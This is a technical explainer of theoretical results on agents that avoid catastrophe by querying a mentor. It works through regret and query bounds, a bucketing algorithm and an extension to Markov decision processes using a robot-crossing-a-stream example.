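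A different ε would not help much. With ten coordinates, the regret bound goes to zero only if c is above 10/11, and the robot then makes random queries in at least 53% of a million rounds.

The VC or Littlestone dimension d weakens the bounds less than n does, because d only multiplies them while n appears in the exponent. In the JMLR paper, Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are "only barely sublinear" when n is large. They attribute this to the number of queries needed to cover an n-dimensional space, and suggest giving the agent a set of examples at the start. They also note that Ortner and Ryabko found the same dependence on n in 2012 for agents that can recover from every error, so the difficulty is not limited to catastrophes.

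### How far from the best possible?

The impossibility result for general mentors does not show how good these rates are, because it relies on policies that become more complicated as the horizon grows. Neither paper proves a lower bound for learnable classes, so better algorithms may exist, and they certainly do for the robot at the stream.

The algorithm in the JMLR paper has a regret bound of order T^(−1/(2n+2)) × log T and a query bound of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)). For the robot, this means about 31,600 random queries and a familiarity threshold of 0.001. With the constants in the proof, the robot makes at most about 880 mistakes, which add at most 0.018 to its regret if L is 0.02. It queries the mentor less than a third as often as it would under Algorithm 1, but its regret bound is about six times as high.

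Much of that difference comes from the settings. With Algorithm 1's settings of 100,000 random queries and a threshold of 0.0001, the JMLR algorithm would have a regret bound of about 0.0006, a fifth of Algorithm 1's. The JMLR algorithm has a better bound on mistakes because its analysis uses the fact that the mentor's policy is in the class.

The appendix of the ICML paper contains another algorithm, designed for inputs with a single coordinate. This algorithm can keep regret below 0.0002 with at most 100,000 queries if the mentor's policy switches actions once.

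A robot that uses all it knows about the policy class can do far better still. Suppose the operator has waded at 0.48 and taken the bridge at 0.53. Every threshold policy that fits these answers wades below 0.48 and takes the bridge above 0.53, so the robot needs to ask only when the depth falls in between. Each answer narrows the gap, and the robot never makes a mistake. It asks in round t only if the new depth is closer to the cutoff than any earlier depth on the same side, which happens with probability at most 2/t. Over a million rounds with a cutoff of 0.5, it asks about 27 times on average.

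| Method | Queries in a million rounds | Additive regret if L = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 of the ICML paper | At most about 111,000 | At most 0.0028 |
| Algorithm of the JMLR paper | At most about 33,500 | At most 0.018 |
| One-coordinate algorithm | At most 100,000 | At most 0.0002 |
| Asking only when thresholds disagree | About 27 | 0 |

Asking whenever the remaining policies disagree does not work for every learnable class. Suppose the operator takes the bridge only in some band of depths, and the robot doesn't know the band's location or width. After a thousand answers of "wade", a narrow band could still lie between any two of the depths it has asked about. The robot would have to ask at every new depth until it found the band, and if there were no band it would never stop. With Algorithm 1, the robot can stop asking, because local generalization ensures that wading in a very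 narrow band is almost as safe as taking the bridge. Algorithm 1 works for both thresholds and bands, although it makes the robot ask far too often when the policy is a threshold.

### When the horizon is unknown

Plaut and colleagues write that the standard doubling trick lets Algorithm 1 run without knowing T. The trick can't make total regret go to zero, because the regret from the first plans stays in the total.

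Neither paper adds up the regret from successive plans, but Theorem 5.2 makes it easy to work out how much remains. Ignoring logarithms, each plan is twice as long as the one before it and has 2^(−1/(2n+1)) times its regret. The total therefore approaches the first plan's regret multiplied by

1/(1 − 2^(−1/(2n+1)))

This factor is about 4.8 with one coordinate, 7.7 with two and 31 with ten. With one coordinate, the first three plans account for half of the total. The number of queries stays sublinear.

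Suppose the robot, with L = 0.02, starts with a plan for 1,000 rounds. Including the logarithms, its regret bound is 0.092 after ten plans, which cover 1,023,000 rounds. If it had known from the start that it would run for a million rounds, the bound would have been 0.0028. As the run continues, the bound approaches about 0.108. Starting with a plan for a million rounds would lower that limit to about 0.015.

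A better schedule can't solve the problem. An agent that doesn't know T behaves the same way in its first thousand rounds whether the run lasts a thousand rounds or a billion. With a perfect mentor, later rounds can't cancel any regret from those early ones. Total regret can therefore go to zero only if the agent never adds any risk, as when the robot asks the mentor at every depth where the remaining thresholds imply different actions.

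In the JMLR paper, Plaut and colleagues make the same remark about doubling in two places. The remark is correct for the part of their method that learns to predict the mentor's actions, which needs only sublinear regret, but wrong for the algorithm that avoids catastrophe if total regret must still go to zero. The theorems are unaffected because they assume that the agent knows T.

### The cost of computing

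Plaut and colleagues say that Algorithm 1's running time per round is at least the number of policies in Hedge's list. Constructing the list takes additional time.

For the robot, a million rounds with 5,000 evenly spaced cutoffs take about five billion elementary steps, which an ordinary computer can handle. But when d is larger, the list can be far too long to use. The concrete algorithm in the JMLR paper uses an even finer list of up to (41T)^d policies. For a million rounds, that is up to 41 million policies if d is 1 and about 10^76 if d is 10.

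Plaut et al. hope to avoid these lists by adapting methods that Block et al. and Haghtalab et al. developed for ordinary online learning with smooth inputs. In each round, these methods make a few calls to an optimization procedure, such as one that finds the policy that best fits the data so far.

A faster method would also have to make few mistakes. Typical regret bounds in online learning are of order √T, even when the learner sees the right answer in every round. The familiarity threshold can't be much smaller than T^(−1/n), or the agent might find every input unfamiliar and never stop asking. Multiplying √T mistakes by a loss of L × T^(−1/n) each gives a regret bound of L × T^(1/2 − 1/n). As T grows, this bound goes to zero with one coordinate, stays constant with two, and grows with three or more. To guarantee that regret goes to zero with more than one coordinate, a faster method would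 need a better mistake bound than √T. The existing proofs get one by assuming that the mentor's policy is in the class.

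## Is learning safely exactly as hard as ordinary online learning?

Plaut and colleagues claim in the abstract of their ICML paper that if an agent can learn a policy class when no catastrophe is possible, it can also learn the class when one is, as long as it can ask for help. Their theorems support this under either of the two classical conditions for online learning, given local generalization, a mentor whose policy belongs to the class, and a known horizon. The converse is false, because an agent with a mentor can learn some classes that no ordinary online learner can.

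### From few mistakes to little harm

In the JMLR paper, Plaut and colleagues prove a more general form of their claim. By Theorem 5, adding the familiarity test to any learner that makes few enough mistakes turns it into an agent that avoids catastrophe. Under either classical condition, some learner makes few enough mistakes for total regret to go to zero with any number of input coordinates.

But "learnable" often means only that the number of mistakes is sublinear in T. The calculation that gave a regret bound of L × T^(1/2 − 1/n) for √T mistakes, where n is the number of coordinates, gives roughly L × T^(a − 1/n) for T^a mistakes. This bound goes to zero as T grows only if a is below 1/n, so any a below 1 is enough with one coordinate, but a must be below 1/3 with three.

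This matters when something other than smoothness restricts the adversary. Blanchard and Kpotufe show that for a class of VC dimension 1, a single rule works under every restriction that makes the class learnable, so the learner doesn't need to know which restriction applies. For thresholds, the robot at the stream would remember the greatest depth at which the operator has waded and wade no deeper. The same reduction could make this rule safe with one coordinate if the number of mistakes it makes grows no faster than T^a for some a below 1. With more coordinates, a sublinear number of mistakes alone would not be enough for this proof, although another proof might work.

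### One question per bucket

Plaut and colleagues give a separate algorithm in Appendix D of the ICML paper to show that the two settings differ. It handles one-dimensional inputs that an adversary may choose without restriction. They limit the number of segments in the mentor's policy instead of assuming a finite VC or Littlestone dimension. A segment is an interval on which the mentor always takes the same action, and the count uses the fewest intervals possible. A threshold policy has at most two segments, and a policy that takes the bridge only in one band of depths has at most three.

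The algorithm, called Dynamic Bucketing With Routine Querying, works as follows:

1. Divide the line into buckets of width 1/g, where g depends on the horizon T.
2. If the agent has no answer from inside the current input's bucket, it asks the mentor.
3. Otherwise, it repeats an answer from inside the bucket.
4. Once a bucket has handled T/g rounds, the agent splits it in half before handling the next input there. Each half starts a new count and keeps any answers that lie inside it.

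The agent needs to know T, but not L or the number of segments. Unlike Algorithm 1, it also needs each input's exact position on the line. Plaut and colleagues don't present this method as practical.

Suppose T is 16 and g is 4, so buckets start with a width of 0.25 and split after four rounds. The operator takes the bridge at depths of 0.55 or more.

| Round | Depth | Bucket | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
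| 1 | 0.52 | 0.5 to 0.75 | Robot asks, operator wades |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.5 to 0.75 | Robot wades, a mistake |
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.5 to 0.75 | Robot wades, a mistake |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.5 to 0.75 | Robot wades, a mistake |
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.625 to 0.75 | Bucket splits, robot asks, operator takes the bridge |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.5 to 0.625 | Robot wades, a mistake |

Without the split in round 5, the robot would have kept wading at 0.70 for the rest of the run. Suppose a longer run has a million rounds and 31,623 buckets that never split, with L = 1. The adversary can show a depth at the left end of a bucket, where the operator wades, and then show only depths at the right end, where the operator takes the bridge. Each mistake can increase the regret by up to about 0.00003, so a million mistakes can produce a regret of about 32. The robot's chance of survival would then be about 10^(−14). In general, regret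 without splitting can reach about LT/g, which grows without limit whenever g is sublinear in T.

Splitting buckets lets the agent make its extra queries where it might be losing the most. It can't observe its losses, so it treats a large number of rounds in a bucket as a sign that losses there may be high.

### Why the total loss stays small

Theorem D.2 in the final ICML text bounds additive regret by 2LKT/g² for a mentor with at most K segments. It bounds the number of queries by (D + 4) × g, where D is the largest distance between two inputs.

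The agent asks at most once in each bucket, so the number of buckets bounds the number of queries. The inputs fall in at most Dg + 2 of the original buckets. Each split uses up T/g rounds, so at most g splits occur, and they create at most 2g new buckets. The total is at most (D + 4) × g. A bucket always contains an answer by the time it splits, and one of the halves inherits it, so each split leads to at most one new query. This lowers the bound on queries to (D + 1) × g + 2.

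The regret bound takes three steps:

1. When the agent doesn't ask, it repeats an answer from the same bucket. By local generalization, it loses at most L times the bucket's width.
2. The agent can make a mistake only in a bucket where the mentor switches actions. Since buckets of equal width overlap only at their ends, each switch causes mistakes in at most one bucket of each width.
3. A bucket of width 1/g handles at most T/g rounds, so it contributes at most LT/g² to regret. The half of it that contains the switch contributes at most half as much, the next half a quarter, and so on. The sum is at most 2LT/g².

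A mentor with K segments switches actions at most K − 1 times, so total regret is below 2LKT/g².

If g = T^c, regret is at most of order T^(1 − 2c) and the number of queries is of order T^c. Any c between 1/2 and 1 therefore makes total regret go to zero while keeping queries sublinear.

For multiplicative regret, the bound is 4LKT/(g²μ_0^m), where μ_0^m is the lower bound on the mentor's payoffs. The theorem requires g to be at least 2L/μ_0^m, so that no mistake reduces the payoff by more than half of that lower bound.

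### Thresholds against an adversary

Suppose the robot crosses the stream a million times, and an adversary chooses a depth between 0 and 1 each time. The operator follows a threshold policy, so K is 2, and L is 1. With g = T^0.75, or about 31,623, each bucket starts with a width of about 0.00003 and splits after about 32 rounds.

The robot makes at most about 158,000 queries under the theorem's bound, or 16% of rounds, and about 63,000 under the tighter count above. Additive regret is at most 0.004. With a perfectly safe operator, multiplicative regret is at most 0.008, so the robot has at least a 99.2% chance of surviving. Over a billion rounds, the bound on additive regret falls to about 0.00013, and the robot asks in less than 3% of rounds.

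Thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension, so no ordinary learner can do comparably well against this adversary. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) gives the standard lower bound for such classes, which is that any learner can suffer regret of T/2 even when some policy in the class is always right. For thresholds, the adversary can use the midpoint strategy and toss a coin each round to decide which action is right, so the learner is wrong about 500,000 times in a million rounds.

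The bucket algorithm can make even more of these mistakes. Suppose the robot first asks at the left end of a bucket and learns that the operator wades there. If the operator's cutoff is only slightly to the right, the adversary can show depths between the cutoff and the right end of the bucket, moving closer to the cutoff each time the bucket splits. The robot then asks once and is wrong in each of the other 999,999 rounds. Its total regret is still only about 0.002, because the most regret a mistake can add halves about every 32 rounds.

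In this sense, the robot has learned to be safe without learning to predict the operator. Ordinary online learning assigns a loss of 1 to every wrong prediction, however close the input is to the cutoff.

### What the mentor and local generalization contribute

Local generalization limits what the adversary gains by choosing depths closer and closer to the cutoff. In the midpoint game, the first depth is within 1/2 of the cutoff, the second within 1/4, the third within 1/8, and so on, so even a robot that was wrong every time would have total regret of at most L.

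A regret of L is much better than 500,000 when L = 1, but it doesn't go to zero as T grows. Most of it comes from the first few mistakes, which a robot can't avoid if it learns the right action only after acting. Suppose the adversary first shows a depth of 0.5 and tosses a coin to put the cutoff near 0 or near 1. The robot guesses wrong half the time, and a wrong guess can add up to about L/2 to its regret. Its expected regret is therefore about L/4 after a single round, however large T is. With a mentor, the robot can ask before it acts, so it can guess only when an input is very close to one the mentor has already answered.

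The mentor would not be enough without local generalization, since Theorem E.2 rules out success in that case even when the inputs are uniform.

### The open case

The bucket algorithm covers some classes with finite VC dimension and infinite Littlestone dimension, but not all of them. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether an agent can always avoid catastrophe with sublinear queries when the policy class has finite VC dimension and the adversary chooses the inputs freely. The theorems in the JMLR paper assume the same two classical conditions, so they don't settle the question.

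The bucket method fails once there is a second coordinate. Suppose the robot measures both depth and current, and the operator's two actions lie on opposite sides of a straight line. This class has a VC dimension of 3. If the robot uses 10,000 square buckets of width 0.01, a vertical line passes through 100 of them. The adversary can force about 31 mistakes in each of these buckets before the bucket splits, and each mistake adds up to about 0.01 to the regret when L = 1. Regret can therefore reach about 31 within 3,200 rounds. Narrower buckets reduce the regret per mistake, but the line passes through proportionally more of them, so the total stays the same. Splitting sooner would reduce the loss, but even one mistake per bucket can add up to a regret of about 1.

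This calculation rules out only the bucket method. Because the boundary is straight, a better algorithm could use answers in a few buckets to estimate roughly where it runs through the others. A general solution would need to exploit finite VC dimension in a similar way for every class, and no published result appears to do this or prove it impossible.

The closest later progress is on learners that can abstain. Goel and colleagues introduced a model in 2023 in which ordinary inputs come from a fixed distribution, but an adversary can insert others. Wrong predictions always count against the learner, while abstentions count only on ordinary inputs. *Tight Mistake-Abstention Tradeoffs for Sequential Prediction under Adversarial Injections* (2026) gives the example of a computer that speeds up its normal work by guessing results in advance. A wrong guess can slow it down, and declining to guess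 on a normal input loses the speedup.

*Distribution-Free Sequential Prediction with Abstentions* (2026) proves that in this model, finite VC dimension is enough if the adversary fixes its choices in advance, even when the learner doesn't know the distribution. The numbers of wrong predictions and penalized abstentions are both at most of order d²T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms. For an adversary that reacts to the learner, the paper's result also requires finite "reduction dimension". The paper leaves the general case open but suggests that finite VC dimension should be enough there too.

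These results don't carry over directly to an agent with a mentor. If abstaining means asking the mentor, a learner that faces only inserted inputs can ask in every round without penalty, whereas Plaut and colleagues count every query. The mistake bound is also too weak in most cases, because with T^(3/4) mistakes the regret bound would go to zero only with one coordinate.

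## Can the agent also earn high reward when its actions shape the future?

The guarantees so far cover only safety, and they compare the agent with its mentor on the inputs that the agent faced. A useful agent must also earn reward, and its actions may affect which inputs it faces later. In the JMLR paper, Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that avoids catastrophe in the earlier sense also earns nearly as much reward as its mentor would have, with no change to the algorithm. This holds even if some actions are irreversible and nobody ever resets the agent.

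### Two separate runs

The environment is now an MDP in which the agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 in every round. The MDP is multichain, so it may be impossible to reach some states from others. As before, the agent learns only from the mentor's answers. It may see its rewards, but the algorithm doesn't use them.

An irreversible step is not always bad. *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes* (2023) gives the example of stirring cream into coffee, and uses "irrecoverable" only for multichain MDPs in which the best achievable long-run reward differs between the separate parts.

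Suppose the robot at the stream now earns 1 for wading across and 0.8 for taking the bridge, which is a detour. The bridge is always safe. Wading is safe up to a depth of 0.5, and beyond that the chance that the current sweeps the robot away is 0.02 times the extra depth, or 0.002 at a depth of 0.6. A robot that is swept away is wrecked and earns 0 in every later round. Otherwise, the next depth is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. The operator wades below 0.5 and takes the bridge otherwise, which earns 0.9 per round on average, or 900,000 over a million rounds.

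If we compared the two only on the robot's own states, a wreck would look harmless. In the wrecked state the operator would earn 0 as well, so the robot would have no regret from then on. Plaut and colleagues point out that some earlier research does measure regret like this, and that an agent that enters Hell then counts as a success. They instead let the mentor and the agent each run for T rounds from the same starting distribution and compare the totals:

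MDP regret = expected sum of r(s_t^m, π^m(s_t^m)) − expected sum of r(s_t, a_t)

Here r is the reward function, s_t^m is the mentor's state in round t of the mentor's own run, and s_t and a_t are the agent's state and action. In the Heaven or Hell example, a mentor who reaches Heaven earns 1 in every round after the first, while an agent that enters Hell earns 0, so the agent's MDP regret is T − 1.

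Researchers have usually considered sublinear regret unattainable in such environments. *REGAL* (Bartlett and Tewari, 2012) observes that it can't be guaranteed for MDPs in general under the usual criterion, because the agent may start in a state from which it can't reach the best states. A mentor who starts in the same state can't reach them either, so that difficulty doesn't arise here. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) concludes from a version of Heaven or Hell that the agent must be able to recover from its mistakes. The method in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (2026) works in finite environments if the agent knows in advance which states each action can lead to, and so where it is safe to explore. Earlier regret guarantees for agents with a mentor in multichain MDPs also required a finite number of states.

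The new definition still measures the agent only against its mentor. Suppose the operator's way of crossing carried a 0.01% risk of a wreck in every round. The operator would last about 10,000 rounds on average and earn a total reward of at most about 10,000, no matter how long the run is, so even a robot that wrecked itself in the first round would have sublinear regret. The guarantee is therefore useful only if the mentor can be expected to last for a large part of the run.

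### Why the earlier guarantees still apply

In the catastrophe model, an adversary may choose each input after seeing everything the agent has done. An MDP is a special case in which the inputs are states and the adversary chooses each one by a fixed rule based on the last state and action. The bounds on mistakes, queries and additive regret therefore hold on the states the agent visits, even though its own actions led it there.

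The answer depends on results that allow the adversary to react. *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) proved that finite VC dimension is enough for learning when a σ-smooth adversary chooses each distribution in response to earlier rounds. Previous work had covered σ-smooth adversaries that fix all their distributions in advance, but in an MDP the distribution of the next state depends on the agent's action.

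Plaut and colleagues build their proof from three reductions, each of which turns one guarantee into another:

1. A learner that does well when it sees the right action after every round also does well when it sees the right action only in a random sample of rounds.
2. A learner that makes few mistakes with limited queries becomes an agent that avoids catastrophe if we add the familiarity test.
3. An agent that avoids catastrophe under every admissible payoff function also earns high reward in an MDP.

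### Learning from a sample of rounds

The first step is the method described earlier, in which an ordinary learner learns only from randomly queried rounds. If k is the expected number of queries and the learner has regret of at most R(k) over k rounds with full feedback, Theorem 1 bounds its regret over all T rounds by

(T/k) × R(k)

The proof multiplies the loss in each queried round by T/k and leaves out the other rounds. This gives the true total on average, because the decision to query doesn't depend on the action. The queried rounds form a shorter game in which the learner sees the right action in every round, so its usual bound applies there. The length of that game is random, with an average of k. Theorem 1 therefore also requires R to be concave, meaning that regret grows more and more slowly as the game gets longer, so that the average of R over the random lengths is at most R(k).

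This gives the earlier bound of about 880 mistakes in a million rounds. The robot's learner makes at most about 28 mistakes on average in the 31,600 randomly queried rounds, and each one represents about 32 mistakes in the whole run.

Plaut and colleagues credit the idea to a 2005 paper by Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and Stoltz, who proved a similar result for one algorithm. The general version matters because the final guarantee requires a learner with unusually low regret. A typical learner has regret of order √k, which is too large for the later steps when there are two or more coordinates. If the mentor's policy is in the class, some learners have regret of at most d when the class has finite Littlestone dimension d, or of order d log k + 1/σ when it has finite VC dimension d and the states are σ-smooth.

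### Adding the familiarity test

The second step adds the familiarity test to this learner. Theorem 5 bounds the catastrophe regret (the additive regret of the catastrophe model) by the number of mistakes times L times the familiarity threshold. For the robot, this bound is 0.0176, which rounds to the earlier figure of 0.018. Since the operator is never swept away, the robot has at most a 1.8% chance of being wrecked in a million rounds.

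The learner's mistake bound assumes that the robot takes the actions the learner recommends, which is a complication when actions affect later situations. Suppose the learner recommends wading at a depth of 0.9, but the robot finds this unfamiliar, asks the mentor, and takes the bridge instead. The robot's next situation then depends on its having taken the bridge.

The algorithm therefore keeps one record of what the robot did and a second in which the learner's recommendations replace the robot's actions. The learner works from the second record. Plaut and colleagues then construct an adversary that would have produced this second record, with the same probabilities, if the learner had been playing alone. The mistake bound holds against every adversary that meets the smoothness condition, so it holds against this one too, even if it looks contrived.

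### From safety to reward

To connect catastrophe regret with MDP regret, Plaut and colleagues add and subtract one quantity, the reward that the mentor's actions would earn in the agent's states. This splits MDP regret into two parts:

- State-based regret is the mentor's reward in the mentor's own run minus the reward of the mentor's actions in the agent's states.
- Action-based regret is the reward of the mentor's actions in the agent's states minus the agent's reward.

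Suppose the robot wades at a depth of 0.6 in round 400,000 and the current sweeps it away. No action earns anything in the wrecked state for the remaining 600,000 rounds. In a separate run, the operator would have earned an average of 0.9 in each of those rounds, so they add about 540,000 to state-based regret. They add nothing to action-based regret, which is −0.2 in round 400,000 because wading earns more than taking the bridge. Action-based regret compares only immediate rewards, so it misses the later loss that state-based regret includes.

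State-based regret is the harder part to bound. The proof shows that the agent and the mentor are nearly equally likely to be in any given set of states, so it doesn't need to work out which states are good. Let R be the bound on catastrophe regret, and let the gap in round t be the largest difference, over all sets of states, between the mentor's probability of being in the set and the agent's.

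1. The gap is zero in round 1, because both start from the same distribution.
2. State-based regret in round t is at most the gap in that round, because rewards lie between 0 and 1.
3. From one round to the next, the gap can grow only because the agent acts differently from the mentor. For any set X of states, compare the probability that the mentor's action would lead from the agent's state into X with the probability that the agent's action does. The gap grows by at most the average of this difference for the worst set X.
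4. For each round, pick that worst set and treat the probability of landing in it as the payoff. The total growth of the gap is then the agent's catastrophe regret for these payoffs, which is at most R.

The gap is therefore at most R in every round, and state-based regret is at most T × R. For action-based regret, we can use the reward itself as the payoff, which gives at most R. Theorem 8 adds the two:

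MDP regret ≤ (T + 1) × R

The payoffs in the fourth step need not measure harm. The set X might be all the states in which the robot is intact, but it could also be all depths between 0.2 and 0.3, and missing that set harms nobody. The proof requires only that the payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and satisfy local generalization. We can choose them after the fact because the agent never sees its payoffs and behaves the same whatever they are. Some of these payoffs may be zero, so the proof uses additive rather than multiplicative regret.

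Using the reward as the payoff requires the reward to satisfy local generalization as well. At the stream it doesn't, because wading pays 0.2 more than the bridge even right at the cutoff. Theorem 9 covers such cases by counting mistakes. Each one costs at most 1 in immediate reward, so

MDP regret ≤ (number of mistakes) + T × R

For the robot, this is at most 880 + 17,600, or about 18,500, roughly 2% of the operator's 900,000. Over a billion rounds, the same calculation gives about 4.4 million out of 900 million, or 0.5%, so the average regret per round falls even though the total grows.

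### Why one mistake can cost T rounds

No proof that starts from a bound on catastrophe regret alone could remove the factor T. For example, an agent with a 1% chance of entering Hell in the first of a million rounds has a catastrophe regret of 0.01 but loses about 10,000 in expected reward. Spreading the risk evenly over the run only halves this loss, because an accident then comes halfway through on average.

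Researchers in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert, call the same problem error compounding. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions the loss can grow with the square of the number of steps, even if the learner can query the expert during training. The learner has to guess in states it never reached in training, and one wrong guess can ruin all the remaining steps. The agent of Plaut and colleagues can always ask its mentor for help, and it does so in unfamiliar states.

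The factor T also makes it more important to know the horizon. The doubling trick leaves some catastrophe regret that never goes to zero. A reme­aining regret of 1% may be tolerable in the catastrophe model, but in an MDP, Theorem 9 multiplies it by T, so the bound on MDP regret becomes linear. The regret itself can actually grow linearly, because a robot that has already run a 1% risk of a wreck loses 1% of all later reward on average.

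### Why avoiding one catastrophe is not enough

A robot that always takes the bridge is perfectly safe at this stream. It earns 0.8 per round instead of 0.9, so its MDP regret grows linearly with the horizon and reaches 100,000 after a million rounds. In the version of Heaven or Hell with a third action, "wait", an agent that waits forever avoids Hell and earns nothing.

Neither agent contradicts Theorem 8, which applies only to agents with low catastrophe regret under every admissible combination of environment, mentor and payoffs. In Heaven or Hell, one admissible payoff is the probability that the next state is Heaven. With this payoff, the mentor's action earns 1 at the start and waiting earns 0, so the agent that waits has a catastrophe regret of at least 1 after one round.

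The robot that always takes the bridge fails in a similar way. Suppose the bridge were the dangerous choice in shallow water, with a risk of 0.02 times the distance below the cutoff. These payoffs satisfy local generalization with the same L and fit the same operator. The robot's catastrophe regret would then be about 2,500 over a million rounds.

The robot can know that the bridge is safe only if someone tells it, and the algorithm has no way to use that information. To be safe under all the payoffs that might be true, the robot has to do what the operator does wherever acting differently could matter, including wading on days when wading is worthwhile. Much of the robot's usefulness therefore comes from copying the operator out of caution.

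### The final bounds

Theorem 10 combines the three steps. With n coordinates, about T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) random queries and a familiarity threshold of T^(−1/(n+1)), it gives these bounds up to constant factors:

MDP regret: L × T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d log T + 1/σ)

Expected queries: T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) × (d + 1/σ + D)

Here D is again the expected n-th power of the largest distance between two states in the run. If the class has finite Littlestone dimension, the terms with σ disappear.

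The regret bound is simply T times the bound on catastrophe regret, which is of order T^(−1/(2n+2)) apart from logarithms.

The table shows the shared factor T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) for a million rounds.

| Coordinates | Familiarity threshold | Shared factor | Share of all rounds | Horizon at which the share falls to 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 31,623 | 3.2% | 10^8 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 10% | 10^12 |
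| 10 | 0.28 | about 534,000 | 53% | 10^44 |

In the query bound, this factor is close to the number of random queries. In the regret bound, the logarithm weakens the guarantee. With a million rounds, log T is about 14, so if L and d are both 1, the regret bound with two coordinates is about 1.4 million even without the term for σ. No agent can lose more than a million over that many rounds, so the bound guarantees nothing. It falls below the maximum possible loss at about 24 million rounds with two coordinates and at about 10^44 with ten.

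Better settings than these follow directly from Theorems 5 and 9, though Plaut and colleagues don't give them. Suppose the agent makes T^(2n/(2n+1)) random queries and uses a threshold of T^(−2/(2n+1)). The learner then makes about T^(1/(2n+1)) mistakes, catastrophe regret is of order T^(−1/(2n+1)), and both final bounds fall to order T^(2n/(2n+1)), again without logarithms. For a million rounds, the shared factor drops from 31,623 to 10,000 with one coordinate and from 100,000 to about 63,000 with two. With ten it is still about 518,000, so better settings help little when the agent has many coordinates.

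### When actions have definite effects

The guarantee for MDPs needs local generalization for transitions. For every pair of states s and s', the JMLR paper requires

‖P(s, π^m(s)) − P(s, π^m(s'))‖_TV ≤ L‖s − s'‖

P(s, a) is the distribution of the next state after action a in state s. The left-hand side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same set of states. Both actions are taken in state s, so the condition limits how much the distribution of the next state can change if the agent takes the mentor's action for s' instead of the mentor's action for s.

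The stream passes this test with L = 0.02. At a depth of 0.6, wading and taking the bridge lead to the same random depth next time, except that wading has a 0.002 chance of ending in a wreck. The total variation distance is therefore 0.002, which is 0.02 times the distance to the cutoff.

It passes because how the robot crosses has no lasting effect other than the risk. Suppose instead that a robot drives along a path and the state is its position between the left edge, 0, and the right edge, 1. Steering moves it exactly 0.1 left or right. The operator steers right below 0.5 and left at 0.5 or above. At 0.499, steering right leads to 0.599 and steering left leads to 0.399.

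In *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Asadi, Misra and Littman (2018) note that the total variation distance is 1 whenever two distributions have no outcomes in common, however close the outcomes are. For this reason, *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction* (2021) calls this distance potentially "overly strong" in continuous spaces. If each action taken in a given state always leads to one particular next state, the distance between two actions is 0 when they lead to the same state and 1 when they don't.

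This has a consequence that Plaut and colleagues don't discuss. In a deterministic environment, the left-hand side of the condition is either 0 or 1. If the mentor acts differently in two states less than 1/L apart, the left-hand side must be below 1 and therefore 0, so from either state, both actions must lead to the same next state. The steering robot violates this for every L, because positions on opposite sides of 0.5 can be arbitrarily close together. It would violate this even if each steering move covered only a millionth of the path.

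Random noise in the steering doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the new position is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. From 0.499, the total variation distance between the distributions produced by steering right and steering left is about 0.68, and this distance doesn't shrink as the robot gets closer to 0.5. The effects of the two actions have to become the same at the point where the mentor switches between them.

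Environments with a few clearly distinct states don't have this difficulty. If all states in Heaven or Hell are at least 1 apart, L = 1 is enough, because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

Asadi and colleagues prefer the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn one distribution into the other. For steering right and left it is 0.2, the distance between the two results, so it still doesn't go to zero at the cutoff. The proof would also lose the guarantee that differences only add up from round to round, which holds for total variation. The bound of Asadi and colleagues on prediction errors allows small differences to multiply, as can happen near a cliff edge, where a small difference in position can decide everything that follows. If each step can stretch distances by 10% and adds a new error of the same size, the total error after 100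 steps can be about 138,000 times the size of one error.

### A weaker condition that would be enough

It hardly matters whether the steering robot passes just left or just right of the middle, as long as both sides are equally good. The condition on transitions rules this case out because it requires the next state to be the same, not just equally good.

Plaut and colleagues split regret using only immediate rewards. They mention that earlier work split it using the long-term value of states and actions, but they don't pursue that approach. A short calculation shows that it would allow a weaker assumption. Suppose the agent acts for the first t rounds and the mentor then takes over. The expected total reward is the mentor's when t = 0 and the agent's when t = T. Delaying the handover by one round changes the expected total in two ways. The agent's action may earn a different reward in that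 round than the mentor's would, and it may change what the mentor can expect to earn afterwards.

The payoff of an action is now the reward that the mentor could expect to earn after it, divided by T, which lies between 0 and 1. If this payoff satisfies local generalization, the changes in later reward add up to at most T × R over the whole run. The changes in immediate reward add up to at most the number of mistakes. MDP regret therefore has the same bound as in Theorem 9.

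The condition is weaker than local generalization for transitions, which implies it with the same L but does not follow from it. It allows two actions to have different results wherever the mentor's prospects are nearly equal after both. It is also harder to check, because one has to judge the whole future after each action, not only the next state.

### How concentrated transitions may be

Unless the policy class has finite Littlestone dimension, the states must also be σ-smooth. In an MDP, this means that after any action in any state, the environment can move to a given set of states with probability at most 1/σ times the set's baseline probability. *Approximate Dynamic Programming with Basis Function Learning* (2026) describes a similar assumption, traditional in reinforcement learning theory, that transitions in continuous spaces have a probability density so that the agent's visits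 don't concentrate on single points.

A σ-smooth stream can include wrecks because the JMLR paper allows any fixed baseline. A uniform baseline doesn't work, since it gives any single state probability 0, while a wrecked robot stays wrecked with probability 1. But if the baseline gives probability 1/2 to the wrecked state and spreads the rest evenly over the depths, the stream is σ-smooth with σ = 1/2.

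The definition limits how many separate traps an environment can have, although Plaut and colleagues don't derive this limit. A trap here is a set of states that the agent can never leave once it is inside. From inside a trap, the next state is in the trap with probability 1, so the trap's baseline probability must be at least σ. The baseline probabilities of traps that don't overlap add up to at most 1, so an environment can have at most 1/σ of them. With σ = 0.1, the limit is ten.

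Whether the theorem applies can therefore depend on how we describe the state. If a wrecked robot's state includes the exact depth of the accident, every depth creates its own permanent state, and no positive σ works. Leaving out the depth merges these states into one trap and restores smoothness, without losing any information the robot could use.

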